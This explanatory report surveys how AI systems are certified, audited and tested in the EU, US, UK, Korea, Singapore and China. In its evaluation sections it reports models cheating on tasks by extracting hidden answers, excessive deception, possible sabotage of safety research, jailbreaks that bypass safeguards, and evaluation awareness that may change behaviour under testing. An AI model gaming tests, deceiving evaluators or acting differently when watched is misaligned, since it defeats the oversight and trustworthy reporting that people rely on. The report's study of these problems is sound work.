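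Suppose a notified body audits the provider of the stadium software and sees from its cloud-computing bills that the certified model has handled almost no images since March, yet stadiums are still receiving thousands of alerts. This discrepancy would be like finding records of implants being made without gel. Under the French courts' reasoning, the auditors would have to ask which model was producing the alerts, compare it with the certified version and, if the answer was unconvincing, test the software at a stadium without warning the provider.

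Other signs are harder to judge. A rise in complaints from wrongly ejected supporters might mean that the software had deteriorated, or only that the provider had made it easier to complain. The Cour de cassation did not decide whether reports of ruptured implants or a US refusal to approve them would have been enough, because the gel records were already enough. A cautious certifier would at least ask the provider to explain the rise in complaints and keep a record of the answer.

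Unannounced audits matter more for software than for implants, because a provider can swap one model for another in seconds. The EU's current medical-device law requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but it does not expressly require any audit to be unannounced. A notified body may therefore have to audit the provider of a biometric system without notice only if it has seen something suspicious.

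The timing of the warning would also affect compensation. If the stadium provider switched models in March and the auditors first saw the bills in September, a court following the French reasoning would probably not hold the certifier liable for harm done in April.

### Private certifiers may be easier to sue

A university that issues a private certificate has no duties under Annex VII, so a claimant would need another basis for suing it. The university's client can sue if the university did not do the work it promised. Their contract may cap the damages, but the cap does not necessarily bind anyone other than the client.

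German law sometimes lets third parties claim under a contract for an expert opinion, if the opinion was meant to win their trust and they based an economic decision on it. The PIP patients could not use this rule. The Bundesgerichtshof noted that TÜV Rheinland's work was invisible to them, and that the CE marking is not a special seal of quality. A "safety certificate" from a university fits the rule much better, because the provider commissions it to show to buyers. A stadium that relied on a careless certificate when buying the software might therefore have a better contractual claim against the university than the implant patients had against the notified body.

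A California court reached a similar result in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). A woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine and sued its publisher. The court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead because the publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own commercial benefit and invited shoppers to rely on the seal. It did not let her sue the publisher as if the publisher had made the shoes.

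A precise certificate reduces this risk. If the university states that it tested version 4.2 in daylight and dry weather, a stadium that uses version 5 in the rain can hardly claim to have relied on the certificate.

### The certificate does not protect the provider

Product liability law makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 updates the EU's rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it online.

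A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and compliance with safety rules is only one of them. If software for detecting strokes misses an obvious bleed and the patient is left disabled, the manufacturer can produce its notified body's certificate as evidence that it developed the software carefully. But the patient can still win by showing that the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

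Under the directive, if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the software was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Meeting the requirement does not create a presumption that the product was sound. The manufacturer has a defence if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, but a voluntary standard would not normally qualify, because the manufacturer could have chosen another method.

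The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the patient under the directive when a third party's failure, such as the notified body's, contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the certifier under national law. The directive does not make certifiers liable, so a patient who wants to sue one must use national law and usually has to prove fault, as the women with PIP implants did.

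The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes. It covers the loss or corruption of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes at all. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or financial loss on their own. An applicant rejected by a biased CV tool, or a supporter wrongly turned away from a match, would have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

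## Who may assess or certify a general-purpose AI model?

Nobody can issue an official EU certificate for a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because the AI Act doesn't provide for one. The model's provider has to show the Commission that it meets its duties, and the AI Office can test the model itself if the provider's information is insufficient. Government institutes and independent evaluators also test the most powerful models, mostly by agreement with the companies that develop them. They report what a model did in their tests, but they don't certify that it is safe or complies with the law.

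### What the Act requires of model providers

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

A model poses a systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

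Neither article gives notified bodies a role, and a model on its own gets no declaration of conformity or CE marking. The designation code for generative AI, AIH 0301, covers only a notified body's assessment of high-risk systems that use the technology. If a CV-screening tool runs on a language model, its provider must assess the tool, but nobody has to certify the model.

A model provider can show compliance by following a code of practice, by following a harmonised standard once one exists for these duties, or by convincing the Commission that some other method is adequate. Only the standard would give the provider a presumption of conformity. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, but its duties under the Act did not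 change.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

### When the AI Office tests a model itself

The AI Office normally starts by asking the provider for documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

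To evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the Commission can demand access to it through an API, which lets other software send the model questions, or through further technical means, including the source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to assess models on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A university researcher could therefore test a model for the Commission without working for a notified body, but a researcher who also advised an AI company probably could not.

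The experts report to the Commission, which decides what to do. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the evaluation reveals no problems, Article 92 doesn't provide for a certificate that the provider could show to customers.

### What the code asks of outside evaluators

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rules on outside evaluators in two appendices to the safety and security chapter. They apply to companies that have signed the chapter and have a model with systemic risk. The main points, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them, are:

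| Question | The code's answer |
|---|---|
| When does a company need outside evaluators? | When it assesses its model for systemic risk, unless an exception applies |
| Who qualifies? | Independent evaluators with relevant academic or professional expertise who follow strict security and confidentiality rules |
| What access do they get? | Adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
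| What are the exceptions? | The company has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts |

Access to a version with few safeguards matters because a normal chatbot may refuse a dangerous request that it could answer. Evaluators who see only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is hiding it. If the model has the knowledge, someone who got around the safeguard or stole the model could obtain it.

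Unlike notified bodies, the code's evaluators don't need an authority to designate them or check their competence first. The company chooses them and judges whether they qualify, although the AI Office can question its choice afterwards. Under the second exception, a company that searched properly and found no evaluator could release a powerful model after only its own tests, which could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce.

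According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), some people read the Act and the code together as implying a need for independent auditors. The article supports this reading partly by stating that AI for loan underwriting needs an external conformity assessment, but providers of credit-scoring systems do their own assessments. The code is better evidence because it calls for outsiders to test the model for systemic risk, though a compliance auditor would also have to check the provider's other duties.

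### What government institutes deliver

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of this work, which covered cyber security, the help models give with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at about 40-fold and says the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. The institute did not set a pass mark, so a customer could cite the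 same result to show that safeguards are getting better or that they still fail.

Some of its tests examine what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. They looked for signs that a model would sabotage safety research and examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

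Companies can decline to submit their models for testing. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to the institute. The institute did test a pre-release version of the model's successor, Mythos 5.2.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests US companies' models under voluntary agreements, and it can test openly available foreign models without permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. The evaluation may help buyers choose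 between models, but it doesn't certify the US ones.

### What METR and Apollo Research conclude

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US non-profit that mainly studies whether AI could do long, difficult technical work without human help. It has tested models both with and without their developers' involvement.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for which it tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research and development projects lasting several weeks. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so its conclusion also relied on its knowledge of earlier models and a little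 information from Anthropic.

In September, METR (2026) asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Over 10 business days, METR used an API to give the model five kinds of task, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's own policies. It also did not try to assess the model's alignment, roughly whether the model reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. The evaluation therefore does not establish whether Opus 5.5 would deceive its users or whether Anthropic kept its promises.

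The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult it can be to get a usable result. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate how much work the model could do without cheating, while counting them as failures might understate its capabilities.

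Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether AI models deceive people or covertly pursue goals. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised it not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because that version deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic later released a different version. Apollo could only advise Anthropic, whereas a notified body can keep a biometric system off the market by refusing it a certificate.

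### Why testing is not certification

METR did not judge Opus 5.5 against stated criteria, so a company that advertised the model as "METR-certified" would be claiming an approval METR never gave. The company could accurately say that METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. Giving an evaluator access to a model proves even less, since a company can allow two weeks of use regardless of what the evaluator finds.

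An evaluator could issue a narrow private certificate if someone first set a measurable limit. For example, if a company promised not to release any model that completed more than two of 20 specified hacking tasks, an evaluator with enough access could run the tasks and certify that a named version stayed within the limit, but it could not certify that the model was safe.

METR has come closer to auditing in its reviews of companies' own risk reports, where it judges a company's claims as well as reporting test results. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. This judgement does not show that the risk was high, and it had no legal effect on the model.

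### AVERI's proposal for graded audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to make such reviews routine. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the institute, which launched publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would also evaluate companies' systems and practices against relevant standards.

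AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, much as outside evaluators do now. A level 4 audit would be continuous and could withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditor. The levels in between require progressively deeper access. AVERI recommends level 1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

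The scale describes how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the model is. A level 4 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous, and a level 1 audit could find no fault in a worse one because the auditor had little time. Reporting the level would be an improvement on the phrase "independently tested", which covers both a week with a public chatbot and a year inside the company. But companies might advertise the level as if it were a safety rating.

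AVERI acknowledges that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind the technology, and that the higher levels are not yet technically feasible. Experience with METR's work suggests several difficulties.

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 days through an API, which shows an evaluator the model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal activity. Companies may hesitate to grant this access because it could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal.

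Even an evaluator with deep access may not be free to publish what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing, so readers know that they must take much of the assessment on trust.

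METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment at four companies, avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though many buyers would want such comparisons. METR defended the pilot but called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

If the audited company paid its assessor, the assessor would have the same conflict of interest that critics see in notified bodies and AIUC. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access and tokens, the units of model use that customers normally pay for. METR also uses some of these tokens for its own research and engineering. These benefits create a weaker tie than a fee would, but a company could still withdraw them. Auditing every leading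 developer each year would also be hard without reliable funding.

Companies may also influence the wording. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed both arrangements, but readers cannot tell from the published text what earlier drafts contained.

The methods for assessing these models are immature. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities studied by METR are also getting harder to measure. An accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but there is no agreed test for whether a model could evade human control. Auditors could still check simpler things today, such as whether a company ran the tests it says it ran and who could have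 copied the model.

### When a model recognises the test

Rain and darkness could make the stadium software's test results a poor guide to later use. Testing the most advanced language models is harder still, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

In December 2026 the UK institute reported results from testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, includes the same figure.

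An evaluator might leave a customer's passwords where an AI agent will find them, to see whether the agent reports them without using them. If the agent behaves well only because the situation looks staged, the test shows little about what it would do at a real bank. A model that can recognise tests has the kind of advance notice that helped PIP hide its unauthorised gel from inspectors.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better in the test than it would have elsewhere. A model can note that it might be in a test and still act as it always does, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often in real work, its suspicion could not explain a difference in behavior between the two settings. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and whether the suspicion changes what it does.

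Anthropic has some evidence on the second point. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its automated behavioural tests, and a judge then scored each one. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers cannot tell whether the awareness made a model look safer than it is.

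Researchers can test whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test by identifying the internal activity that goes with that recognition, weakening it and running the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result overstated how well it behaves. Apollo cites an earlier use of this technique on Claude Mythos Preview as a reason to give outside evaluators white-box access. Without that access, evaluators would have to rely on the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

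Developers could also rely less on tests before release and monitor the model more closely in use. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitoring software catch misbehaviour are weakening. A certificate that relied on monitoring to make up for uncertain tests would need evidence that the monitoring works.

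### The US framework: voluntary testing or a licence?

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced AI models before release. It calls for a classified process to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

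Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They would also work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

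Formally, a company may refuse to participate and still release its model. The argument that the framework works as licensing is based on the possible consequences of refusing. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

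Events soon strengthened this argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The department imposed the export controls under separate powers, so they do not prove that the testing framework is compulsory. But developers have a strong reason to cooperate after seeing a competitor lose its best products for over two weeks.

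*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. A licensing law would normally specify what companies must prove and let them challenge a refusal. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still described the review process and the definition of a frontier model as unclear. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner listed which models it covers and who may read it among the open questions.

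This secrecy may be partly justified, because a public list of the hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But it also means that a company whose model has been through the process can truthfully tell customers only that the government had access to the model before release. Customers cannot look up whether there were any criteria or which ones the model met.

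## Who certifies AI systems outside the European Union?

The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Singapore and China have no general equivalent of the EU's notified bodies for AI. In most of them, developers can choose to have private organisations assess their AI systems, and a good result helps developers mainly in court or with buyers. The two large exceptions are Illinois, which will require outside audits of the biggest AI developers from 2028, and China, which makes providers of many public chatbots file with the government before launch.

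| Place | Who gives the assessor authority | What follows legally |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | A federal agency recognises private laboratories for certain equipment, not for AI in general | Employers may use the approved equipment where the rules demand approval |
| California | A state agency will designate verifiers | A court can treat an audit as relevant evidence |
| Connecticut | A state department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot | The developer can use the result in some private lawsuits |
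| Illinois | The developer hires an independent auditor | The developer meets its duty to have an annual audit |
| United Kingdom | UKAS, the national accreditation body, can accredit assessors | Nothing under a general AI law |
| South Korea | Private organisations run voluntary schemes | Public bodies must give certified systems priority consideration |
| Singapore | Companies can run the official tests themselves | Nothing |
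| China (filing) | The internet regulator reviews the provider's application | The provider may offer the service to the public |
| China (certification) | The state approves certification bodies | The effect depends on the product |

### How the US approves electrical equipment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, relies on private laboratories much as the EU relies on notified bodies. Its standards often require employers to use only equipment that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has tested or approved, according to OMB.report's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)*. The duty falls on employers, but manufacturers seek approval because employers could not otherwise buy their products.

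Under OSHA's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, a laboratory must test equipment for safety and list, label or accept what passes. It needs suitable staff and facilities for each kind of equipment, and it must be completely independent of the manufacturers, sellers and employers concerned. Where necessary, it must inspect the factory to check that later units match the one it tested. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, so approval to test power tools does not extend to gas detectors.

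OSHA's rules once required or implied that only two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, could certify products. According to OSHA, other testing organisations complained of lost business, and the agency replaced the two names with criteria that anyone could try to meet. OSHA can also revoke recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008 after finding deficiencies in the company's testing and certification, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

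A recognised laboratory could certify that the wiring will not shock anyone or start a fire in a warehouse's parcel-sorting robot that uses AI to recognise objects. A certificate under an electrical standard would not show that the robot's software detects a worker's hand on the conveyor belt.

OSHA's system works because a federal rule requires approved equipment and a detailed standard specifies what the laboratory must test. No federal law requires approval of AI systems as such, and no comparable standard covers AI in general, although some federal agencies examine AI within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does with many medical devices. Pre-release testing of frontier models under the June 2026 executive order is formally voluntary and does not create a class of licensed private testers.

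Standards are harder to supply. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). They said it lacked standard audit procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. They were opposing a bill, so they had reason to stress the difficulties, but the committee largely agreed with them. It concluded that California's earlier audit proposals had failed mainly because nobody had settled who may audit AI, by what standards, and who holds the auditors to account.

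### California's SB 813 and the shield that disappeared

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for "independent verification organisations" that assess the risks of AI systems. Under an earlier, much bolder version from March 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by the certified system, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

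Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, while still answering to the state. The shield was meant to give developers a reason to submit to those standards voluntarily.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee feared that firms would stop looking for dangers once they had a certificate, since knowing about a danger could only hurt them. It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

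The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, thought the shield was unnecessary and harmful. A court can already consider whether a developer followed good safety standards when it decides whether the developer was careful. They argued that a victim should not have to bear the loss if the certifier's standards were poor.

The bill might also have benefited its sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, which told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. Several opponents doubted that any other organisation in the country would qualify. OSHA had a similar problem with its two named laboratories, though Fathom would still have had to apply.

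The shield shrank in two steps. In spring 2025, the author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later draft dropped the presumption too, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates that round of amendments to January 2026. The pedestrian's family would have fared differently under each version:

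| Version | Effect on the family's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The claim fails against both companies unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The developer is presumed careful until the family produces evidence to the contrary, and the fleet company gets no protection |
| As signed | The audit is one piece of evidence among others |

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer could cite an audit as a sign of care, and the family could ask why the developer ignored what the auditor told it.

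### What California's two laws require

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency designates verifiers and must publish its criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028. Companies, non-profits and universities can apply. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and say which benchmarks and methods they would use. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

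SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's new "audit requirements", but the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or selling AI. It also requires the agency to state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system. Without the liability shield, a developer would hire a verifier mainly to reassure customers and insurers and to have evidence to show a court.

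A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, follow rules on independence and sign a statement that they followed the law. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register. Registration requires information and a fee but seems to involve no test of skill, so it will be weaker evidence of an auditor's competence than a designation under SB 813.

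An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A university would probably not need to register if it only counted the stadium software's false matches, but it probably would if it also told the provider that the provider's procedures satisfied a Californian statute. The EU has no comparable rule for private auditors of AI, who can sell such an opinion without registering as long as they don't mislead anyone.

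The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an intermediate draft that would have had a seven-member commission write the standards. It argued that no seven people could understand health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission in August and told the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

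TechNet, a trade association, warned that developers would face different and possibly incompatible "best practices" in each state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance raised a similar objection, while OpenAI backed both of California's new laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 813, thought it more dangerous to have no accepted way of deciding who is qualified to test AI systems. Fragmentation is a real problem, but a modest one in California as long as verification there is voluntary.

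### Other states, and Congress

Connecticut's governor signed a first version of a verification pilot in May 2026, as part of a broader online safety law (BABL AI, 2026). Legislators had already passed a replacement, HB 5222, which became *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The replacement pilot is due to run from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk, and the state approves the scope.

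A developer may use the verification as evidence only when a private party sues it over an injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the approved scope. If a verifier had checked a chatbot only for data leaks, for example, its finding would be inadmissible in a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice. The developer loses the right to use the verification if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. It can never use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

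Other states have gone less far. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigned for it. An Ohio bill to create a licence for verifiers was still in a House committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

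California will designate verifiers, but using them will be voluntary. Illinois will require developers to be audited by an auditor of their choice. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, disclose conflicts of interest and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. A clean report would show that the developer complied with the statute and had working internal controls, but it would not certify any model as safe.

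A federal law could combine the licensing of verifiers with a requirement that developers use them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as a plan for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition might lower prices and improve methods, but it would also renew the Senate committee's worry about lenient certifiers unless the federal licence had strict conditions.

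### United Kingdom: professional standards first

The UK government has appointed UKAS as the sole national accreditation body under the Accreditation Regulations 2009. UKAS checks laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against the same international standards as its European counterparts. A certifier can seek accreditation to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but neither the accreditation nor the resulting certificate is a legal condition for selling AI.

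Product laws can still require an outside assessor. Software that detects strokes is a medical device in Britain as well, and higher-risk devices need assessment by an "approved body", the British counterpart of a notified body. The medicines regulator designates these bodies. Their authority comes from medical-device law, so it does not cover CV-screening tools or stadium cameras.

For everything else, the UK government wants a market in third-party AI assurance, its term for testing, auditing and certifying AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of this work: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying their methods, and accrediting their companies.

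It favours starting with individual assessors rather than the companies they work for. Accreditation means testing a company against a standard, and the standards for assessing AI are still immature. If UKAS accredited companies too early, it might lock in methods that later proved poor and give buyers false confidence in them. Individuals can commit to honesty, independence and relevant training before anyone agrees on the best test for bias.

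Even for individuals, the department did not launch a certificate immediately. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a framework of the skills assurers need and guidance on the information they should be able to see. It also planned to open an £11 million fund in 2026 for new assurance methods. This sequence is cautious, but it gives buyers little help in the meantime, because a well-trained assessor who follows a code of ethics can still use a bad test.

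### South Korea and Singapore: voluntary schemes

Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science ministry to support verification and certification that private organisations carry out on their own initiative, for example by funding research, equipment and training. It also requires businesses to try to have "high-impact" AI certified before they offer it. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to certified products.

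The Korean definition of high-impact AI includes systems that make important judgements about people in hiring. A company selling a CV-screening tool in Seoul should therefore try to get it certified, but may sell it without a certificate. If a ministry were buying such a tool, a certified one would have an advantage. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing organisation, runs one existing scheme, which certifies the trustworthiness of AI products.

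The company can also ask the ministry to confirm whether its tool counts as high-impact. The answer determines which duties apply, but the company could not honestly advertise it as government approval.

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework and a set of software tools. The government launched it in 2022 and later handed it to a foundation as open-source software. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. A company uses the original toolkit to run technical tests on conventional machine-learning models and provides evidence about its own processes. It can show the resulting report to customers.

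AI Verify sets no pass mark, so even a badly biased tool can truthfully be described as "tested with AI Verify". Its developers state that it does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias. A company can run the tests itself, so a report may involve no outsider. If the CV tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, AI Verify can measure the gap, but the company and its customers have to decide whether to accept it.

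Singapore has since also used outside testers. In 2025 the foundation and the government ran a pilot that paired specialist testing firms with companies using generative AI, to learn how to test whole applications. The pilot produced lessons about testing methods but did not license the testers.

### China: filing is not certification

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Providers apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator examines the application before the service may launch, so in practice filing works much like a licence.

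The provider can do the security assessment itself or hire an outside firm. A national standards committee described the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and has people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate set of questions tests whether the model refuses when it should, and another tests whether it refuses too often.

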